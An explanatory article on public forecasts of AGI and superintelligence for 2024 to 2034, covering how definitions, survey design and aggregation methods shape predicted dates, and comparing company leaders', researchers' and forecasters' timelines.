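# Public forecasts of AI for 2024 to 2034 and the claim that AGI will make people obsolete

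## What has been predicted for AI between 2024 and 2034

Since 2024, researchers, heads of AI companies, economists and experienced forecasters have published many forecasts for the years up to roughly 2034 about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, when, and how it will affect people. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. Some also predict superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and some predict that people will become obsolete, meaning no longer needed for some purpose such as paid work.

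Predictions of this kind are nearly as old as computers. In 1964 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told the BBC at the New York World's Fair that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines, and that people should think it a privilege to be "stepping stones to higher things". Clarke expected computers to start thinking within a generation, according to TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (2026), but did not say when they would "completely out-think their makers". Academics of the time were more cautious. When Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London in 1972, most answered that something like human-level machine intelligence was fifty or more years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right that it would not arrive before 2022.

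### Why 2024 to 2034

Several widely read publications of 2024 looked about ten years ahead. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an investment firm, published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays subtitled "The Decade Ahead". He extrapolated past trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", with superintelligence by the end of the decade. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), used the headline "AI from now to 2034" and cautioned that he had a financial stake in the outcome and held a minority view in the industry. The same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu published a far more modest estimate of what AI would add to productivity over ten years.

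Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024 (full text in Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文*). He wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" but might take longer. His reason was that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, had improved predictably as developers gave it more computing power and data.

Altman's phrase "a few thousand days" covers a wide range of dates. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under fourteen. Counted from the date of Altman's essay, that range runs from spring 2030 to mid-2038. Gary Grossman, writing in VentureBeat in late 2024, interpreted the phrase as "by 2034", which is one possible reading. Altman's essay also did not define superintelligence,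 so readers could not tell from the essay alone whether it had arrived. A year later, in September 2025, he made a more definite prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to TechRadar.

The ten-year period is a convention, and the forecasts don't match it exactly. Aschenbrenner's dates all fall before 2031, while Altman's range extends beyond the end of the period. Counting from June 2024, a quarter of the decade had passed by December 2026, which is enough to compare some of the early predictions with events.

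### Forms of forecast and the meaning of a median

The simplest forecasts give a single date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has for decades predicted AGI by 2029. A single year is hard to interpret because it could be the forecaster's most likely year, the earliest conceivable one or an outer limit. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. That is the early end of a range, and it commits him to little about the middle.

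Company targets should be kept separate from single-date forecasts, because a company can move staff and money to meet a target and usually helps decide what counts as meeting it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", and it now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

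In 2026, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such surprise is weak evidence against the forecasters, though a long run of them would be strong evidence.

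In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers' combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Conditional forecasts tie one event to another. Altman's essay, for example, predicts that AI will be a scarce resource and mostly a tool for rich people if companies and governments do not build enough infrastructure. If the condition is never met, the forecast goes untested. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still consider conditional forecasts the most directly useful kind for policymakers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. They point out that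 knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

A scenario is a story of linked events. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AGI arrives around 2027, the United States government starts its own AGI project in 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous steps have happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Defence planners still use scenarios to prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing on how probable they are, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way.

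News reports about AGI dates often quote a median, which can mean two things. For one forecaster, or for a combined distribution such as the one from the 2023 survey, the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For a group of people who each name a year, it is the middle answer. If five people answer 2028, 2030, 2033, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2033, but the average is 2047 because the one very late answer raises it. A median can also include answers of "never", which cannot be averaged with years.

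A median of 2047 means that researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, not that they expected it that year. The other 50% covers later years and the possibility that it never arrives. They gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Their forecast is compatible with HLMI arriving in 2030 and with it still not existing in 2060. Under this forecast, HLMI is also more likely to arrive after 2034 than before.

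The spread around a forecast's median is as informative as the median itself. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of the longest software task that the best AI model at the end of 2026 would complete in half of its attempts. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would need. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance to a figure below about 15 hours and a one in five chance to a figure above about 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

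### AI in December 2026

AI can now solve problems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century, and it does much of the routine technical work inside the companies that build it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day, although no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI's products alone have more than a billion weekly users. Models remain weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.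 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How far test results carry over to ordinary work is disputed. In METR's assessment of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. He does not dispute that the systems are impressive, but says forecasters built their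 forecasting models before such data existed and should now revise them.

### Capability, social change and obsolescence

Public debate tends to treat three claims as one: that AI will reach a certain capability, that society will change because of it, and that people will become obsolete. Each can be true even if the next is false. OpenAI's research department, where AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) work beside human researchers, is a small example with unusually detailed records.

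Agents had some of the capability by March 2026, when they completed an estimated 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October the figure was 46%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The organisation of the work changed more slowly at first. As late as June, the agents together put in less effort than the human staff. Help Net Security reports that by September the department logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

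The researchers have not become obsolete. They still set priorities and judge results, and they seldom hand high-level planning to agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable time to correct. Between January and September, the documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77%, partly through new hires. However, when OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer in one version of the question was 40% of the team's headcount. That is a substantial share, though researchers who thought their human colleagues wholly dispensable would have offered all of it.

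In a whole economy, the delay between capability and change can be far longer than a few months. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. They doubt that AI must take as long, since companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, the delay explains some apparent disagreements. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting when AGI will first exist and the other when it will have major effects.

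AI could also bring change without AGI. The experts Axios described as the mainstream in 2024 doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, but they still expected great value from AI.

People with similar views on AI's capabilities disagree about whether it will make people obsolete. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that within a year or two AI would be able to do anything that a human can do, and said that in the longer term "probably none of us will have a job". Altman's essay of the same year also predicted superintelligence, but he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", since people want to create and to be useful to each other. He expected significant change in labour markets, though he thought most jobs would change more slowly than most people suppose. The two differ on whether people would still want things from one another after machines overtook them intellectually, and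 whether that would amount to jobs, which no test of an AI model can settle.

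## When AGI is expected, and how its definition changes the date

AGI forecasts published in 2026 range from 2028 to 2098. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The rest comes from wording, because people use the same term for different events, and a small change in a survey question can move the typical answer by decades.

### Four definitions and one test case

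AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider only what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

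OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most detailed definition, which comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by a nonprofit. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, one better than about nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The human standard is performance in 2025, so professionals who improve by using AI do not raise it.

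| Definition | Work the AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Included | Below human labour | Not necessary |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Included | Below human labour | Not necessary |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Not specified | No limit | Not necessary |
| LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Up to five times human labour | Necessary |

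Suppose an AI can prove theorems that specialists would be proud to publish, but cannot run a small office for a year. It answers each email and pays each invoice correctly, but over the months it forgets what it agreed with the landlord, orders the same printer twice and lets a dispute between two employees grow until one leaves.

This AI is not HLMI, however hard the theorems it proves, because HLMI covers every task and the AI fails at least one. It is not full automation of labour either, because that covers every occupation and the AI cannot do an office manager's job.

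Under OpenAI's definition, whether the AI counts as AGI depends on what else it can do. Proving theorems is a tiny part of the economy, so that skill matters little. If the AI also writes software, drafts contracts and deals with customers better than people do, it might outperform them at most economically valuable work and still fail in the office. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and each choice could give a different date.

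Under LEAP's wording, whether the AI passes depends on how one divides up the office manager's job. If emails, invoices, rotas and orders all count as separate tasks, they could easily make up 90% of it. The AI would then pass in this occupation even though it can't keep everything going at once, which is what makes an office manager useful. If responsibility for the whole year counts as a large part of the job, the AI fails, and failing in one occupation is enough to miss LEAP's definition. Cost can also matter, because an AI that did everything better than people but at three times the price would meet LEAP's definition without being HLMI.

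With a looser definition, AGI may already exist. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The theorem-prover arguably meets that definition if it has enough other skills. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of respondents said AGI was already here, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Because these figures total more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or will arrive within five years. Either they expect a breakthrough very soon or they did not consider the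 two questions together.

A forecaster can also give separate dates for when AI will be able to do a job and when it will actually do it, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives an even chance that it lasts less than ten years. His date for AI doing most office work could therefore be about a decade later than his date for AI being able to do it. HLMI, full automation of labour and OpenAI's definition all concern ability. LEAP also requires a product on the market, but not that anybody has bought it.

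### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led all four AI Impacts surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace says in *FAQ* that the team paid respondents and sent many reminders, and that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting people with strong views on its dangers. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

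The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
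| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 HLMI was expected in 45 years, and in 2024 it was expected in 18, so the wait fell by 27 years in eight calendar years. Nearly all of the change in the expected date came after the 2022 survey. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the expected date became thirteen years earlier. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, which might have changed the answers, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

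The forecast date for full automation has moved less steadily. Researchers put it 28 years later in 2022 than in 2016, then moved it 48 years earlier in a single year. Swings that large suggest that many respondents have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot.

For the years up to 2034, the chance of an early arrival matters more than the median date. In 2023 the team asked half of its respondents for the probability of HLMI within ten years, or by 2033. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. For full automation within ten years, the median was 0% and the mean was 6%. Adamczewski (2024) reports these figures in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts.

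The sample is probably not perfectly representative, and some of its known biases make the dates too late. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than other respondents. In 2024, the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Sarma and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, because people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to make a career of it.

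Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different concern, that the 2023 survey may have favoured alarmists. Grace replies that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried people did not produce the risk figures, but weaker evidence that the dates are sound. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable, since the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

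The survey's age is a larger problem. The 2024 results came out more than eighteen months after respondents gave their answers. A researcher who answered in December 2024 had not seen AI agents do a large share of the research at leading laboratories. The 2042 date is the most recent from a large survey of AI researchers, but it reflects what they thought two years ago.

### Why full automation comes so much later

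The two dates look contradictory. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI. This applies even to the office manager, whose job involves more than individual emails and invoices, because running an office for a year is itself a task and HLMI covers every task.

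Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what accounts for the gap. They randomly divided respondents between the questions, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way of asking changed the answer. The questions also differ in several other ways that could explain it.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so those asked about full automation may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would delay it. A rough calculation shows that this cannot explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. In the 2023 data, HLMI reached a 50% chance by 2047, while full automation reached only 20% by 2051. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 20%, it would have to prevent three in five of the cases in which machines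 would otherwise have become that capable. Researchers would need to think a disaster of that kind more likely than not within 28 years. Few can have been that pessimistic, since 68% thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who only reads the words "every task".

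Respondents may also have understood "occupation" and "task" differently. The preprint version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that "occupation" brings physical work to mind more readily. The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last give this only limited support. Most of these researchers named work like their own. Computer and mathematical occupations came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Nursing and surgery are partly physical, but if robots had been the main worry, plumbers and electricians would probably be near the top.

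Some respondents may have estimated when machines would be adopted, although the question told them not to. A machine can perform a task in a laboratory, but replacing a whole occupation sounds like something that happens in workplaces, with contracts, unions and regulators. Counting adoption could plausibly add one or two decades to an estimate, but it would have to add more than five to explain the whole gap in the 2024 survey.

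The most likely explanation seems to be question order and misreading together, but nobody has tested it. AI Impacts could easily test it by asking some respondents about full automation without first asking about single occupations. Until someone does, neither date should be called the researchers' real opinion. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has received far more publicity than the full automation date, so most readers have seen only the earlier one. He prefers to combine the two sets of answers, which for 2023 gives a 50% chance by 2073. The combined figure stops people from picking the date they prefer. But it lies about midway between two answers that cannot both be right, and few respondents may believe it.

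### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gave only three points on a curve of probability over time. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability that HLMI is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how probable it was that HLMI would be feasible within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

Respondents asked for probabilities give much later dates than those asked for years, although the two methods should agree. In 2023, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. Grace (2022) reported the same pattern in the previous survey, with 29 years against 46. A typical respondent who named a year for a 50% chance said 20 years, while a typical respondent who named probabilities gave only 30% at 20 years and did not reach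 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts does not know which method is more accurate and gives both equal weight, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points using the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so AI Impacts chooses the one that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability the person gave and p̂ᵢ is the one on the curve. This formula gives every five-point gap the same weight, although the difference between 94% and 99% is much more important than the difference between 50% and 55%. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (odds of several thousand to 1). Adamczewski replaced the gamma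 curves with flexible ones that match all three points and found that the overall result hardly changed. The poor fits therefore misrepresent some individuals' answers but are not a reason to distrust the published date.

The final step is to combine the curves, and the choice of method makes a large difference. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 90%. Their mean is 34%, which is far from all three estimates, while their median is 10%. A confident minority pulls the mean above the median for early years, and people who still think the event unlikely hold it down for distant years. In Adamczewski's calculation with the mean, the probability of full automation reaches 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority gives low probabilities even for years centuries away.

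Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. The median respondent expected full automation to have a 50% chance of happening within 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

Statisticians sometimes recommend another method, the geometric mean of the odds, because it gives more weight to extreme probabilities. With it, forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%. An ordinary average gives just over 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects that the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second. The method is unsuitable for the survey data because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one would decide the result. Adamczewski used the median, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". No method is clearly right, and the final year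 alone doesn't show readers that there was a choice of method.

Researchers also disagree more than the combined curve shows. Adamczewski found that one large group put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero and another put it near 100%, so almost none of them held a view close to the combined forecast of about 50%. When he combined the forecasts for tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. He recommends reporting two points on the curve and the range of opinion, and never the median year alone.

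### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP differs from the AI Impacts surveys mainly in that it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's main report, describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. When the panel's forecasts change, one can check whether individuals have changed their minds, which is impossible when each survey draws new respondents.

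In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as LEAP defines it, would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying the figures gives a better idea of what the experts believe. It puts the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it shows that the condition moves the median by seven or eight years. The chance by 2034, where many forecasts end, must be below 20%.

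The panel forecast whether more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is about what people will say and only indirectly about AI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, earlier results of this type caused confusion, and the institute corrected its report after criticism.

LEAP's date is later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. This is surprising because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and accepts five times the cost of human labour. The panel also answered in 2026, after a year of rapid progress, which should have made its date earlier. LEAP's requirements for a commercial product and majority agreement may add a few years, but the difference in respondents probably matters more. AI Impacts surveys only people who publish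 AI research, while LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles. A stricter definition does give a later date when the same people answer both questions, but comparing different groups under different definitions does not show how much of the difference comes from the definition.

The panelists have changed their minds only gradually. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

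### Company leaders and sceptics

Some company leaders have brought their forecasts forward much faster. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away (2030 to 2035). By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, or possibly sooner. In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could come in two to three years, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) puts his new dates at 2028 or 2029. The later end of his range moved about six years earlier in ten months.

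In April, Hassabis also listed several problems that researchers still had to solve to reach AGI. Models do not keep learning from new experience, they lose track of information during long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes even though they can do difficult mathematics. An AI would need to overcome all of these to run the small office for a year. He therefore seems to predict an early date even under a demanding definition of AGI.

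Sam Altman's date of 2030 is for AI that surpasses human intelligence. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is earlier, 2028, but such a system could excel at AI research and still be hopeless at running an office. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. His date is harder to compare because he avoids the term AGI and described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. His description also included proving theorems, which looks much less far-fetched in December 2026 than it did when he wrote it.

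Forecasters outside the companies disagree just as widely. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has argued that AGI is several decades away. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives no date but disputes one of the main reasons for expecting AGI early. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but he does not think this shows that general intelligence will keep accelerating by itself.

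The sceptics may expect the same progress over the next year as people who expect AGI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree on test scores and still disagree about how much better an AI must become before it can take over research or an ordinary job. This makes the dispute hard to settle early, because a year of good benchmark results is consistent with AGI in either 2029 or 2055.

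### Interest and inside knowledge

Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates for AGI. They raise money, recruit staff and sell products on the expectation that AI will soon be far more capable, and an investor who thought AGI was forty years away would pay less for a share of the company. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That motive is respectable, but it means his public statements are partly attempts to influence people and may differ from the forecast he would make in private.

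Forecasters do not always benefit from predicting an early date. A chief executive who announces that a powerful and possibly dangerous technology is two years away also invites regulation. Erdil has a commercial reason to make automation sound close, but argues that it will take decades. Academic researchers have interests too, which may be why they named occupations like their own as the last that machines would take over. A forecaster's interest in a prediction is a reason to check it, but does not show whether the predicted date is too early or too late, or by how much.

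*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of staff at Anthropic with those of American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, against 5% of American workers. Evidently, employees who don't speak for the company don't find its leaders' public forecasts ridiculous. But the survey comes from Anthropic itself, its employees may own shares in the company, and people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for a job there.

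The staff also reported larger time savings from AI. Of those who used it at work, 59% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who used AI at work. That fits the main reply to the charge of self-interest, which is that people inside the companies see what outsiders cannot, including unreleased models and tools that few other workplaces have. But employees of an AI company also do a lot of programming, and current models are especially good at it. Their experience may show what everyone will experience later, or only that programming is unusually easy to automate.

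Outsiders can now check part of the reply, because the companies have begun to publish internal figures. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The figures make it hard to argue that the leaders have no evidence for their forecasts, but the companies choose what to measure and when to publish it.

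METR provided a better test in the autumn of 2026, when it estimated how fast Anthropic was working. It judged that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. As a result, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group outside the companies, changed their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Previously, even the group member with the earliest dates had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

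This supports the claim that inside information matters, because people with no AI products to sell moved their forecasts towards the leaders' dates after receiving some of it. But these forecasters already expected AGI early, and the milestone they dated is much narrower than AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz drew a weaker conclusion from the same estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. If he is right, outsiders already had much of the information but discounted it because it came from the companies.

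That discount now looks too large for short-range forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that over the previous eighteen months company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while other groups had mostly underestimated progress. Inside knowledge should help most at this range, since companies can see in their unreleased models roughly what the public will see some months later. It helps less with the problems on Hassabis's list. A company can measure how quickly its agents write code, but it has no comparable record of how long it takes to invent an AI that keeps learning from experience, and forecasts of 2028 and 2050 differ over how long that will take.

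## Forecasts made by extending trends and writing scenarios

Many of the best-known dates for AGI come from extending a trend. The forecaster chooses something measurable that has grown steadily, assumes a curve for its future growth, and decides what level it must reach before AI counts as AGI or passes some earlier milestone. The forecast date is when the curve reaches that level. Anyone can check the past growth, but the choice of curve and level is a judgement, and it often affects the date more than the past growth does.

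### Aschenbrenner's factors of ten

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power used to train models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less computation, and he credited them with another half an order of magnitude a year. The two gains multiply, so he estimated that the total, which forecasters call "effective compute", was growing about tenfold a year.

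He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected it to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude in the four years to 2027, and his best guess was about five, a factor of 100,000. He compared GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4 with a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of similar size could produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

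Aschenbrenner also expected companies to make better use of the models they had, which he called "unhobbling". A model can use more of its ability when it can reason step by step or use a computer than when it must answer at once. He cited estimates that individual techniques improved results on some tests as much as 5 to 30 times more computing power would. But he thought the overall gain was hard to measure, and described it mainly as a change from a chatbot to something more like a remote colleague.

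The weak step in Aschenbrenner's argument is comparing GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, because that level of ability has no unit of measurement as computing power does. GPT-4 could answer legal questions better than such a student but failed at some things a child can do. Someone who compared it to an erratic clerk instead could accept all of Aschenbrenner's figures and expect five more orders of magnitude to produce only a very good clerk.

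Chips and electricity also limit how long such a trend can last. Aschenbrenner accepted this and imagined a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030 that would need more than a fifth of American electricity production. He expected growth to slow after that, so he thought AGI would probably either arrive this decade or take much longer. The limits appeared sooner than his growth rates suggest. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computing power than GPT-4.5 in pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which Josh You of the research group Epoch AI considers unrealistic. The same increase every three years would require almost five times more capacity each year, which he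 thinks might be feasible.

Some earlier growth was also easy because the resources it needed already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, and predicts that some of the conditions behind that growth will fade.

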